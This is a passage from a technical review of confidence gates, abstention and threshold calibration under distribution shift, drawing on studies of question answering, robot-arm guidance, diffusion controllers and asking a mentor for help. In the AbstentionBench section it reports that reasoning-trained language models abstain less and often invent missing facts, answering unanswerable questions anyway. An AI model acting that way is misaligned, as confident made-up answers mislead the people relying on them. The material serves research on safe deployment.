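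The weighted conformal method uses a different likelihood ratio from Heng and Soh's. It estimates how much more common each input is under the new conditions than under the old, then weights errors on held-out data by this ratio to set the interval's width. If too few held-out examples resemble the new input, it abstains. Under severe shift it abstained on 85% of points on average, and on 98% in the five datasets where the new inputs lay outside the training range. Lawal and colleagues consider this the right response, because no method that learns only from the old conditions can guarantee its accuracy outside them. On the concrete data, the method still produced intervals for about eight points per run, but only 67% of these intervals contained the true value. It also needs a batch of inputs from the new conditions to estimate the ratio.

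These results make it hard to choose a score in advance. Settings that improved the intervals on held-out data from the old conditions also tended to improve them under mild shift (rank correlation 0.40), but not under severe shift (0.04). The datasets are small, with at most 3,000 training examples each, and only the air-quality data come from a sensor deployed in the field.

### Questions from unfamiliar sources

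Systems that process text often receive familiar and unfamiliar inputs together, and Kamath and colleagues tested such a mixture in 2020. They trained BERT, a small language model by today's standards, to answer questions about Wikipedia passages from the SQuAD dataset. Half of the test questions came from SQuAD and half from one of five other datasets, which covered news, trivia and web searches. For each trust score, they measured the share of questions the system could answer while keeping 80% or 90% of its answers correct.

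| Trust score | Answered at 80% accuracy | Answered at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 48% | 21% |
| Disagreement across 30 dropout runs | 25% | 15% |
| Average probability across 30 dropout runs | 57% | 30% |
| Error predictor trained on SQuAD | 54% | 27% |
| Error predictor trained on SQuAD and a second source | 56% | 29% |
| Perfect ordering of the same answers | 75% | 67% |

BERT's top probability was more overconfident on the unfamiliar half of the questions than on the familiar half, so it ranked the mixed set poorly. The error predictor is a separate small model that uses the lengths of the passage and the answer, along with BERT's five highest probabilities, to estimate whether BERT's answer is right. It worked best when its training data included 1,600 questions from a second unfamiliar source, even though the unfamiliar questions in the test came from a different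 one. Adding examples from the second source to BERT's own training data, and using the top probability to decide which questions to answer, helped less, with 52% of questions answered at 80% accuracy.

Disagreement did much worse than the average probability, although both came from the same dropout runs. One likely reason is that all 30 runs can give an answer the same low probability, such as 0.1. Disagreement is then zero, but the answer is probably wrong.

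In *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022) tested whether such gains carry over to other tasks. They used BERT on 17 datasets for question answering, spotting duplicate questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They measured the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the average error rate across all levels of coverage. On familiar data, dropout lowered this area by only 0.28 points for the sentence-judging datasets, and on unfamiliar data the typical gain was even smaller.

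Every alternative did worse than the top probability on adversarial datasets, which researchers write to mislead models. One of these datasets pairs sentences that share nearly all their words but differ in meaning. Dropout raised the average error by more than 1.7 points on the duplicate-question tasks. Varshney and colleagues explain that averaging many runs cannot help when most of the runs are wrong. They also trained their error predictors only on familiar data, without the second source of data that gave Kamath and colleagues their best predictor. Neither experiment shows how well these scores work on much larger models.

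### Removing part of the evidence

Ortiz also repeated the video test of Gemini 2.0 Flash with 6 frames from each video instead of up to 18. The model's median stated confidence was 0.9 both times, and the average fell only from 0.83 to 0.80. Ortiz concludes that the model's confidence does not track how much evidence it has.

The gate did better than that conclusion suggests. At the stricter threshold from the first test, 0.71, the share of questions answered fell from 63.7% to 53.7%, while the error rate among the answers stayed at about 9%. Without a threshold, the error rate rose only from 23.6% to 27.4%, so many questions were still answerable from six frames, and there was no reason for confidence to fall by two thirds as the frame count did. In the example Ortiz uses to illustrate overconfidence, the model saw six frames of two dogs playing and gave a wrong answer with a confidence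 of 0.70, which the 0.71 threshold would have blocked.

The evidence against the model's internal probabilities is stronger. In a separate run, Ortiz used the probability that the model gave to its chosen answer. When the model saw only the first half of each video, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the average probability fell only from 0.87 to 0.86. With only the second half, accuracy was 78.7% and the average probability did not fall. The accuracy drops amount to about 11 to 15 questions out of 300, so they show a weakness in this score but don't measure it precisely.

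### Questions that have no answer

Many language-model systems have no separate gate, so the only protection is the model's own decision to abstain. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some are about things nobody knows, some rest on false premises, and some leave out necessary facts, such as the weight of a dog whose owner asks how much of a medicine to give. Some have answers that changed after the model's training, a form of distribution shift. The researchers mainly measured the share of these questions on which a model declined to give a definite answer. Another language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

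Performance ranged from nearly perfect on one dataset of unknowable facts to almost zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. When answers had changed since training, models with higher accuracy tended to abstain less.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained to reason step by step with the models they were built from, and found that this training reduced abstention by an average of 24%. Abstention also dropped on mathematics and science questions, the subjects that reasoning training targets. When the researchers removed the facts needed to solve a problem, the reasoning models often invented them. Raising the reasoning limit of one of these models, s1.1, from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed level or fell.

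The team suspects that the training reward reduced abstention. They tested an openly published model at successive stages of training and found that it abstained less after the stage that rewarded answers a program could check. Such a reward resembles tests that give no credit for "I don't know".

The reasoning text expressed doubt more often than the final answers did. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models' internal states contain information about whether a problem has a solution, even when the models answer it anyway. An external gate might use this information, but it would have to deal with false alarms. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubt in the reasoning text as abstention, they also wrongly flagged more answerable questions. A system prompt describing when to abstain made models abstain more often without many such errors.

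Tests on newer models gave similar results. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares six pairs of open models, including versions of Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1, and attributes the reasoning models' weaker abstention to their reasoning training. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) covers robot instructions, using 6,069 image-request pairs. Six leading vision-language models abstained on 41.3% of requests that named an object missing from the scene, but on only 2.6% of requests that could refer to more than one object. Raising GPT 5.4's reasoning effort made it abstain less.

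Putting a threshold outside the model does not help if the confidence scores carry too little information. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which tests models on images and documents, one model's scores were so close together that even a threshold chosen using the correct answers amounted to abstaining every time.

### Inputs chosen by an adversary

An attacker can search for inputs that raise or lower the score. Hein and colleagues started with noise images, on which four ordinary networks had average confidences between 0.46 and 0.83, and changed each pixel by up to 30% of the brightness range to raise the confidence. The average rose to 1.000 in all four networks, so no practical threshold would have stopped these images. Their specially trained networks kept the average at or below 0.16 under the same attack. An attacker could also lower the score below the threshold, which might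 switch off a correction that would have prevented a collision. A stricter threshold would make this easier, because the score would not have to fall as far.

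## Choosing a threshold that limits harmful interventions

The break-even rule needs a trust score that is an accurate probability, and few scores are accurate on unfamiliar inputs. Designers can instead set the threshold from observed outcomes. They collect held-out cases in which they know whether the guidance helped or harmed, check how much harmful guidance each possible threshold would have let through, and choose one that keeps harm below a stated rate. The score can then be on any scale. If it separates helpful from harmful guidance poorly, the threshold has to be high and the gate will block a lot of useful guidance, but harm will stay below the stated rate. This limit holds only while the cases met in use resemble the held-out ones.

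### Limiting the error rate among answers

Suppose a model answers only the questions that pass a threshold, and its operator wants at most 10% of those answers to be wrong. On held-out questions, 22 pass and the model gets all of them right. If the true error rate were 10%, the probability of getting all 22 right would be 0.9²², or 9.8%. The operator can therefore rule out an error rate of 10% or more with 90% confidence. With 21 right answers, the probability would be 10.9%, which is slightly too high for 90% confidence.

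When the sample contains errors, the operator adds up the probabilities of seeing that many errors or fewer, which gives the Clopper–Pearson bound. For the same target and confidence, the bound allows one error in 38 answers or 14 in 200, so the observed error rate in a small sample has to be far below the target.

Geifman and El-Yaniv brought guarantees of this kind to deep networks in 2017. Their method sets a threshold so that the *selective risk*, the error rate among the answers the network gives, stays below a target with high probability.

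A designer who tests 50 thresholds and keeps the loosest one that passes has up to 50 chances to accept an unsafe threshold by luck. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, use a standard remedy called Learn-then-Test. They fix the candidate thresholds on one half of the calibration data, then test them on the other half from strictest to loosest, and stop at the first failure. An unsafe threshold can be accepted only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes by luck, so the 10% limit on the chance of a mistake applies to the whole sequence. However, the fewest questions are answered at the strictest thresholds, so the first tests have the least evidence. In one run, the strictest candidate failed and ended the search, although looser ones would have passed.

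### Taking the 90th percentile of harmful cases

Conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer described in a 2005 book, sets thresholds by rank. Engineers mostly use it to make prediction intervals wide enough to cover, say, 95% of the errors on held-out cases. It can also set a gate's threshold from the held-out cases in which guidance did harm.

Suppose there are 19 such cases for the robot arm. The improvement head predicted these changes in success rate, in percentage points:

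−31, −26, −22, −19, −17, −14, −12, −10, −8, −6, −4, −2, 0, 2, 4, 7, 9, 12, 18.

A gate that opened on every positive prediction would have opened on six of the 19 harmful cases. To limit the false positive rate to 10%, the designer sets the threshold at the 18th-lowest score, which is 12, and opens the gate only above it. The 19 scores divide the number line into 20 intervals, and the next harmful case is equally likely to fall in any of them. Two of the intervals lie above 12, so the gate has a 2 in 20, or 10%, chance of opening on that case.

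The rank is 90% of one more than the number of harmful cases, rounded up. Here that gives 0.9 × 20 = 18. With eight cases the rank is nine, but there are only eight scores, so the threshold becomes infinite. A 10% limit therefore needs at least nine harmful cases, which take longer to collect when guidance is good because they are rarer. If guidance harms 2% of tasks, finding nine takes about 450 tasks, each run both with and without guidance.

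The 10% is also an average over all the sets of 19 cases that the designer might have drawn, so the rate for any one set can be higher. A threshold from 19 cases has about an 8% chance of letting through more than 20% of harmful guidance. With 199 cases, the true rate typically differs from 10% by about two points. The Clopper–Pearson test accounts for unlucky samples by stating a confidence level, but it requires a stricter threshold.

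*Conformal risk control* (Angelopoulos et al., 2024) extends the method from yes-or-no errors to any loss with a known maximum, provided that raising the threshold never increases the loss. The designer adds one imaginary case with the worst possible loss to the calibration data and picks a threshold that keeps the average loss within the limit. With 99 tasks and a limit of 5%, the real tasks may include at most four harmful interventions, because (4 + 1)/100 = 5%. The loss can also reflect severity, for example by counting a dropped sponge as 0.1 and a broken glass as 1.

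This version limits harmful interventions as a share of all tasks. It can't directly limit them as a share of interventions, because that share can rise as the threshold rises. For example, a low threshold might lead to 50 interventions, 5 of them harmful (10%), and a higher one to 20 interventions, 4 of them harmful (20%). Limiting this share requires a test such as the one Saeed and colleagues use.

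### Steering a robot arm by language

Jeong and colleagues applied the percentile rule to their robot arm. To create the guidance, they recorded 50 videos of the arm per task, and a vision-language model described each stage. GPT-5.4 rewrote each sequence of descriptions in 16 ways, and the team ran the arm with the rewrites to see which wording raised its success rate most. They trained the guiding network on the best sequences.

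The improvement head was trained on the same trials and adds a layer of 64 units on top of the guiding network's internal representation. The simplest gate opens whenever the predicted change in success rate is zero or more. In testing, it opened in 38.92% of the cases where guidance did harm.

For calibration, the team used scenes and wordings that neither network had trained on, with 20 samples for each combination. They kept only the cases where guidance lowered the success rate, then set the threshold using the percentile rule with a 10% target. When confidence is below the threshold, the arm falls back to the original instruction.

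The simulated test covered ten household tasks in four scenes with five wordings each, and 50 runs of every combination.

| | No gate | Uncalibrated gate | Calibrated gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases in which the gate opened | 100% | 38.92% | 9.31% |
| Helpful cases in which the gate opened (ties included) | 100% | 70.18% | 67.77% |
| Success rate | 70.93% | 74.96% | 75.96% |

Calibration removed about three quarters of the harmful interventions and very few of the helpful ones, which implies that few helpful cases had predictions between zero and the new threshold. Jeong and colleagues also tried target false positive rates from 5% to 40%, and the measured rate stayed close to each target.

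The effect on success was smaller. Without guidance, the arm succeeded about 70.0% of the time, averaged over the four scenes. Guidance on every task added less than one percentage point. The uncalibrated gate added another four points, most of the total gain, and calibration added one more.

Calibration helped most where the base policy was already good. In the VLA's original scene, the success rate was 92.4% without guidance, 92.5% with the uncalibrated gate and 95.0% with the calibrated one. With unfamiliar objects added to that scene, the uncalibrated gate lowered success from 89.8% to 88.5%, while the calibrated gate raised it to 90.9%. In the scene used to train the guidance, the base policy succeeded 51.2% of the time, and both gates raised that to about 64%.

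The reported rates imply that guidance was harmful in about 44% of episodes. Harmful interventions therefore fell from 17% of all episodes to 4%, and from 30% of interventions to just under 10%. Preventing harm in 13% of episodes raised success by only one point, so the guidance must have lowered the chance of success in those episodes by roughly eight to ten points on average. Some of that harm may be noise, because a success rate measured over 50 runs has a standard error of up to seven points, and chance can make neutral guidance look slightly harmful.

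On the real arm, the team tested four tasks in three versions each (the original, one with extra objects and one with a reworded instruction), with 30 runs per version. Calibration reduced the false positive rate, the share of harmful runs in which the gate opened, from 61.11% (55 of 90) to 2.22% (2 of 90). The gate opened on all 270 helpful runs before calibration and on 269 (99.63%) after it. The average success rate over the 12 versions was 37% without guidance, 71% with the uncalibrated gate and 73% with the calibrated one.

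The clearest case was placing a bowl on a microwave and closing the door. When the instruction was changed to "put the bowl on top of the oven and close the door", the arm succeeded in 66.7% of runs without guidance and 46.7% with the uncalibrated gate. The calibrated gate raised the rate to 70.0%, one more successful run than without guidance.

There were ninety harmful runs, and the microwave task contributed exactly ninety runs, so all the harmful runs probably came from that task. If so, the gate only had to distinguish one task from three others, which is easier than recognising harmful guidance in general.

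Jeong and colleagues calibrated the threshold on cases with the same kinds of scenes and wordings as the test cases, and they limit their guarantee to such cases. These scenes and wordings were unfamiliar to the two trained networks. They report results on entirely new tasks only for the uncalibrated gate. In simulation, that gate raised success from 36% to 88% when the task was to put soup and butter in a basket, but lowered it from 40% to 30% for tomato sauce and butter.

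### A gate that accumulates evidence

The arm's gate runs once, on the opening scene. A gate can also accumulate evidence while the system is still forming an action. Sun and Cheng (2026) built such a gate in *LRT-Diffusion* for offline reinforcement learning, where a controller learns only from recorded behaviour. Their controller is a diffusion policy, which refines random numbers into an action over 50 steps.

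The network has two outputs. The background output, trained on every recorded action, serves as the base policy. The "good" output is trained only on the fifth of actions with the highest estimated advantage over the controller's expected result in the same situation. At each step, both outputs give an update to the partly formed action, and the sampler adds random noise.

The trust score measures which suggestion better explains where the action went. If σ² is the variance of the noise, each step adds

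(squared distance to the background suggestion − squared distance to the good suggestion) / 2σ².

Suppose the background suggestion is 0, the good suggestion is 1 and σ is 1. If the action is 0.8, the step adds (0.64 − 0.04)/2 = 0.30 to the score, and if the action is 0.2, the step subtracts 0.30. As the score passes the threshold, the gate moves the next step towards the good suggestion. In practice, it does this gradually to keep the calculation stable.

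To set the threshold, Sun and Cheng first choose a false-alarm rate α, the share of runs in which they allow the total to pass the threshold even though the background output is the correct model. They then simulate 3,000 to 5,000 runs and use the matching percentile of the totals as the threshold. They repeat this several times because the threshold affects the runs. With 5,000 runs, they can be 95% confident that the true rate exceeds the target by at most 1.9 percentage points. This bound is useful for a target of 10%, but not for the smallest target they tried, 0.1%, because the true rate could still be about 2%.

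The calibration procedure runs the same sampler that later controls the robot, so α is in effect the share of actions for which the total ends above the threshold. It limits how often the controller departs from the base policy, whether or not the departure helps, so a false alarm is not necessarily a harmful intervention.

Sun and Cheng tested the gate on simulated running robots and compared it with a common alternative, which pushes each action towards a higher estimated value. The table gives the total reward and the share of unusual actions, meaning those far from any action recorded in similar situations. "Mixed" recordings come from a robot's whole training run up to medium skill, and "medium" recordings come from a half-trained controller.

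| Robot and recordings | Gate alone | Value guidance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mixed | 329 (1.8% unusual) | 363 (6.3%) | 366 (6.7%) |
| Half-cheetah, mixed | 558 (1.1%) | 598 (13.1%) | 615 (13.9%) |
| Walker, mixed | 315 (0.4%) | 373 (3.8%) | 375 (3.9%) |
| Hopper, medium | 744 (9.2%) | 1,176 (9.3%) | 1,197 (11.3%) |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 3,526 (3.6%) | 4,404 (5.1%) | 4,452 (5.0%) |
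| Walker, medium | 568 (10.8%) | 2,282 (5.3%) | 2,448 (4.9%) |

The gate alone earned less reward than value guidance on all six datasets. On the mixed recordings, it lost 7% to 16% of the reward but avoided most of the unusual actions. On the medium walker recordings, it lost three quarters of the reward and produced twice as many unusual actions.

Combining the two methods gave the highest reward everywhere, but the gain was usually smaller than the variation between training runs. Sun and Cheng also reported each method's best setting, which favours the combination because its best was chosen from 25 settings and each of the others' from five. The comparison has no results for the background output alone, so it doesn't show whether the gate's interventions improved on the base policy.

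### When use no longer resembles calibration

The percentile rule works because a new harmful case is equally likely to rank anywhere among the old ones. This is true if the old and new cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Cases drawn independently from the same distribution are exchangeable.

Suppose the improvement head overrates harmful guidance by 10 points in a new kitchen. Adding 10 to each of the 19 scores in the example raises the number above the threshold of 12 from one to five. The false positive rate is now about 26%, and only new paired trials would reveal the increase.

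In the engineering tests by Lawal and colleagues, conformal intervals covered at least 94.6% of true values on every dataset when conditions stayed the same, close to their 95% target. Under severe shift, average coverage was between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give an interval, including the conformal ones. Even under mild shift, coverage for the worst-served group was 5 to 10 percentage points below the average.

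A shift can also leave the guarantee intact but make it less useful. Suppose harmful and helpful tasks keep their old scores, but harmful ones rise to 90 of every 100. At the calibrated rates from the simulated arm, the gate opens on about 8 of the 90 harmful tasks and 7 of the 10 helpful ones. The false positive rate is still 9.31%, so the guarantee holds, but more than half of all interventions now do harm.

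Some methods offer guarantees even when calibration and deployment data come from different distributions, usually by abstaining far more often or asking for help. A system can instead keep the same type of gate and adjust its threshold during use, based on either new labels or the confidence scores alone.

### Recalibrating on new labelled cases

Saeed and colleagues studied language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as the category of a customer's message. They tested two sizes of the Qwen3 model in nine shifted settings, with three training runs each, for 27 tests per model. The target was at most 10% wrong answers.

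They first tried thresholds fixed in advance, calibrated on familiar tasks and on two other datasets standing in for future shifts. With the top probability as the trust score, the smaller model exceeded the target in 15 tests and the larger one in 5. A learned score that also used the gap between the two best options and the number of options reduced these counts to 5 and 3. Their conformal method, which answers only when a single option remains plausible, exceeded the target in 14 tests with the smaller model and 9 with the larger. It limits how often the set of plausible options misses the right answer, rather than how often the answers given are wrong.

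Stricter calibration helped in a later analysis. The team calculated one threshold from the familiar tasks and another from the stand-in shifts, then applied the higher one to every input. The two models exceeded the target in only 3 and 2 tests, but the larger model answered 53% of questions instead of 60%. The team found this rule after looking at the results, so it needs a new test. With a 5% error target, their full system never exceeded the limit, but only because it could rarely certify a threshold and so answered almost no questions.

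The system also checks unlabelled inputs for signs of shift and switches to a stricter threshold after an alarm. On general-knowledge questions, which the models often got wrong with high confidence, this cut the share of simulated streams over the target from 98% to 44% for the smaller model but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. On a set of customer requests, it raised the smaller model's share from 20% to 38%. The stricter threshold blocked about two thirds of the answers, and the rest were no more accurate.

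When labels arrive from the new conditions, the team retrains the model and calculates a new threshold from 160 labelled cases. On the customer requests, the retrained models chose the right category 89% and 96% of the time, but none of their answers passed the old thresholds. With new thresholds, the smaller model answered 44.5% of requests with 4.5% errors, and the larger one answered 67.0% with 3.5% errors.

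The method worked less well on messages about financial news, where the smaller model answered 5 of 400 and got two wrong, while the larger one answered 22 of 300 and got six wrong. The smaller model also had an 11.6% error rate on its original tasks. These figures come from one training run, and Saeed and colleagues call certification on 160 cases fragile. Labelling 160 cases for the robot arm would also be expensive. The old threshold stays in use until the labels arrive.

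Saeed and colleagues also put a gate on retraining, so that a new model replaces the current one only if it does significantly better on 80 held-out cases and loses at most five points on earlier tasks. The gate rejected every update on a control set with nothing new to learn. It also rejected gains of 2.5 to 7.5 points on the financial messages in all three runs of the larger model, because 80 cases were too few to confirm them. That model finished at 65.9% accuracy on those messages, while methods that accepted every update reached 69% to 73%.

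### A threshold that follows recent scores

Labels are often unavailable while a system runs. *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses only the scores. In its method, TUSA, a network with 4 million parameters can reject the next word from a language model with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which then generates another candidate. The small network performs close to chance on most words, so correcting every word adds a lot of noise.

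The trust score multiplies two numbers. One measures how far the small network's probabilities for accepting and rejecting a word are from an even split. The other measures how rare the word is, so that words like "the" score close to zero. The gate opens when the score is at least α times the average of the last K scores, where α and K are settings that the designer chooses. (This α is a multiplier, not an error rate.)

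With this gate, the small network supervised about half of the words. Zhu and colleagues used another model to judge the replies on three safety benchmarks and compared them with those of a system that supervised every word. Overall preference improved in 14 of 15 comparisons, by up to 15.6 points. In the comparison with the largest gain, helpfulness rose by 36.2 points and harmlessness fell by 5.5. Harmlessness fell in eight of nine comparisons for the Mistral models and rose in five of six for the Llama models. So for the Mistral models, the closed gate often blocked corrections that would have made replies safer.

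Zhu and colleagues argue that the moving threshold makes the method robust to distribution shift because an uncertain supervisor produces scores near zero. The formula doesn't support this when all scores fall together, because the threshold falls with them. If every score drops to a tenth of its old value, the average of recent scores soon does too, and the gate opens as often as before.

Suppose the scores alternate between 0.8 and 0.4, α is 1, and the average covers the last ten scores. The threshold is then 0.6, so the gate opens on every other word. When the text moves to an unfamiliar subject, the scores fall to 0.08 and 0.04. The old scores keep the threshold high and the gate closed for ten words. After that, the threshold is 0.06 and the gate again opens on every other word, even though the supervisor is now almost guessing.

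If every score falls by the same amount, the gate can even open more often. With α at 1.2 and scores alternating between 0.8 and 0.7, the threshold is 0.9 and the gate never opens. If every score falls by 0.6, to 0.2 and 0.1, the threshold becomes 0.18 and the gate opens on half the words.

A moving threshold does help when scores become too high. If an unfamiliar subject doubled every score, a fixed threshold might trigger an intervention on every word, while a moving one would soon return to its usual rate. Whether scores rise or fall, a moving threshold stabilises the intervention rate without using any information about whether the interventions help. Recalibration on labelled cases can show whether a cautious model is usually right or usually wrong, as it did for the customer requests.

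Designers can require a score to pass both the moving threshold and a fixed minimum. In the example with alternating scores, a minimum of 0.3 would not change how the gate behaves on the familiar subject, but would keep the gate closed on the unfamiliar one. Designers have to use labelled cases to set the minimum, because the scores alone don't show which scores are too low.

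## Abstaining and asking for help when the shift is unknown

A threshold set on old cases limits harm only while new cases resemble them. If new inputs may differ in any way, no system can guarantee a correct answer to every one. For example, training pictures that show only bowls are not enough to determine how a robot arm should hold a wine glass. Some guarantees are still possible if the system may abstain or ask for help, but each requires extra information, such as a batch of the new inputs, a person's answers to questions, or a known limit on how fast outcomes change between similar inputs.

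### PQ learning

Engineers can often collect inputs from the new conditions before anyone has worked out the right answers. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, use such unlabelled inputs in a setting they call *PQ learning*, after the training distribution P and the test distribution Q. The learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q, and produces a classifier and a gate. With high probability, two rates must add up to no more than a small number ε:

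- the share of inputs from P on which the classifier abstains
- the share of inputs from Q that it answers wrongly

The second rate is the share of all test inputs, including unanswered ones, that the classifier gets wrong by answering incorrectly. A classifier that answers a tenth of the inputs and gets half of those wrong has an error rate of only 5%.

The definition sets no limit on abstention under the test distribution Q, because abstaining every time can be right when all the inputs are unfamiliar. But the abstention rate under Q can exceed the rate under the training distribution P by at most the *total variation distance* between the two. This distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If a tenth of the test inputs come from a region that training never covered and the rest look like training inputs, the distance is 0.1, so abstention rises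 by at most ten percentage points.

In general, a gate fixed before the test inputs arrive cannot meet this standard. Most classifiers misclassify at least one ordinary-looking input, and a spammer who finds such an image can send it to a content filter thousands of times. The gate will let every copy through, but looking at the test inputs as a batch reveals the repeated copies.

Suppose a sensor reading is dangerous when it falls inside some unknown interval, and every training example was safe. The dangerous interval must lie in a gap that contains no training examples. If a gap contains 3 of 1,000 test readings, the classifier can call them safe and risk only three errors, but if it contains 300, the classifier should abstain on all of them.

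Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, extends this reasoning to other classes of classifiers:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Search for a second classifier of the same type that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test inputs.
3. Abstain wherever the two disagree, then search again among the remaining test inputs. Stop when no such classifier exists.

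The method assumes that the correct rule belongs to the class and that h fits the training examples perfectly. The correct rule is then a possible second classifier, so if h were still wrong on more than a share ε of the test inputs, the search would have found one and continued. Each round removes more than a share ε of the test inputs, so with ε at 5% there are at most 20 rounds. The algorithm never abstains on a training example, which implies that it rarely abstains on new inputs from P. Rejectron searches directly for disagreement, whereas a deep ensemble relies on chance to produce it.

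The guarantee depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For intervals on a line, the VC dimension is 2. With 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test inputs, the bound then limits errors to 7.6% of the test inputs and abstentions to 7.6% of ordinary ones, with 95% confidence. It holds even if an adversary who knows h picks the test inputs. Halving the bound takes roughly four times as much data, compared with twice as much when there is no shift. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this slower rate is unavoidable for some classes.

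Kalai and Kanade avoid it by returning to Chow's fixed cost of abstaining, α. Their algorithm considers every classifier that fits the training data and abstains where this most reduces the worst loss that any of them could imply. For a class of VC dimension d, with n examples of each kind, the expected loss per test input is at most

α × total variation distance + 2d log₂(3n)/n.

In the interval example, with α at 0.1 and a distance of 0.1, this is 0.010 + 0.006 = 0.016. Running the algorithm does not require knowing which tenth of the inputs is unfamiliar.

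Goldwasser and colleagues trained a simple variant on handwritten lower-case letters. In one test they added capitals, and in another they repeated letters that the classifier had got wrong. The system was highly accurate on the letters it classified, and most of those it rejected were capitals or repeats.

These guarantees require the correct answer for a given input to stay the same. The drone's worn motors violate this condition. The guarantees also weaken when no classifier in the class is perfect. If the best one errs on 1% of inputs in both distributions, a combined rate of errors and abstentions on the order of 10%, the square root of 1%, can be unavoidable.

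### Learning when to stop

A controller's early actions affect the inputs it receives later. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to imitation, where a controller learns by copying an expert. The learner gets recordings of the expert's situations and actions in a training environment, but only of the situations in the test environment. For a self-driving car, the training recordings might come from cars with full instruments and the test recordings from dashboard cameras in another city, which show the road but not the steering commands.

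The learner must produce a policy and a rule for stopping it. The policy should rarely stop in the training environment, and in the test environment it should perform almost as well as the expert until it stops. Running Rejectron separately at every time step would satisfy both conditions, but the number of recordings needed would grow with the square of the episode's length. Goel and colleagues instead check whole stretches of behaviour.

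The SeqRejectron algorithm starts with all the candidate policies that match the expert's recorded actions. It picks one to control the system and a few others as *validators*. The controlling policy continues while every validator would take the same action, and stops at the first disagreement.

A small number of validators is enough. Suppose we draw 20 policies at random from the same pool and note when each first disagrees with the controlling policy on a recorded drive. By symmetry, the chance that a particular one disagrees strictly before the other 19 is at most 1 in 20. So at least 95% of the time, 19 random validators stop the drive no later than the twentieth policy would. The minimax theorem from game theory implies that some way of drawing the validators achieves this rate, on average over the recordings, against every policy in the pool. The pool includes the expert's own policy,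 so the car usually stops before it departs from what the expert would do.

For policies that always take the same action in the same situation, the bounds on stopping and extra cost shrink with the square root of the number of recordings. Episode length affects the bounds only through the largest possible total cost and the number of candidate policies. With a million candidate policies and 58,000 recordings from each environment, the theorem still only limits stopping in training to about 7% of episodes and the extra cost to 28% of the largest possible cost, with 95% confidence.

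An expert may also vary its actions, passing an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. For such experts, SeqRejectron measures how far each validator's action probabilities differ from the controlling policy's at each step. It adds up the differences for each validator and stops when any one total passes a threshold θ, so a higher θ means a later stop.

Goel and colleagues tested this version on a simulated lunar lander. The learner trained on 30 recorded flights in still air and received 30 unlabelled flights with a side wind and a stronger initial push. It used three validators, and the expert took over when the learner stopped. Over 20 trials, handovers in still air fell quickly to almost none as θ increased, while handovers in wind declined much more slowly. At θ = 2, the gate distinguished the two conditions. As handovers in wind became rarer, performance worsened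 towards that of the learner flying alone.

The main results do not include a comparison with a gate that hands over to the expert at random times, so some of the savings may come from the expert flying more. The team also replaced the game-theoretic choice of validators with a simpler method, sampling policies that roughly fitted the still-air flights and keeping those that disagreed most with the learner in wind. The theorem therefore does not strictly cover the program they tested.

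If costs are counted only until the learner stops, a car could steer towards a cliff and give up control just before the edge, and the crash would not count. Goel and colleagues therefore also analyse a measure in which the expert finishes the episode and costs are counted to the end. This measure penalises a learner that hands over a situation from which even the expert cannot recover.

### Asking a mentor when mistakes are irreparable

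*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) drops the assumption, common in learning theory, that a learner can recover from any mistake. At each step, an agent observes an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, but the agent never observes this probability. The product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run.

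An agent's chance of surviving a run is the product of its chances of surviving each step, so small risks matter. An agent that is 99.99% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues define regret as the mentor's chance of getting through the run minus the agent's. They want both regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as runs get longer.

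Without further assumptions, no algorithm can achieve both. The proof divides the possible inputs into many sections and sets the safe action in each by an independent coin toss, so an answer about one section gives no information about the others. Each wrong action adds only a tiny risk, but the agent repeatedly meets inputs from sections it hasn't asked about, where it can only guess.

Suppose a run has a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions. The agent asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections, so it guesses wrong on roughly 450,000 steps. If each wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000. The mentor's actions carry no risk. In the worst case, an agent must therefore keep asking on a fixed share of steps, however long the run, or it is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

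The result changes if the mentor's behaviour follows a learnable pattern. Suppose the mentor lifts mugs by the handle if they are wider than some cut-off and by the rim otherwise. Each answer then narrows down the cut-off, which helps the agent work out how to lift mugs it has never seen. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and query rate both approach zero when the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. One version requires the class to have finite VC dimension and the inputs not to concentrate too heavily in any small region. The other allows an adversary to choose the inputs but requires the class to have finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter limit on complexity.

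### Similarity to earlier questions

The algorithm combines an ordinary learner with a distance check. The learner proposes an action for the current input, and the check finds the most similar earlier input for which the mentor chose that action. If that input is too far from the current one, the agent queries the mentor. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action. The learner also queries the mentor at random now and then, even on familiar inputs, which reveals mistakes that the distance check would miss.

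Only earlier inputs with the same action count as support. If the mentor has grasped many similar mugs, but always by the handle, those answers don't support a proposal to grasp one by the rim.

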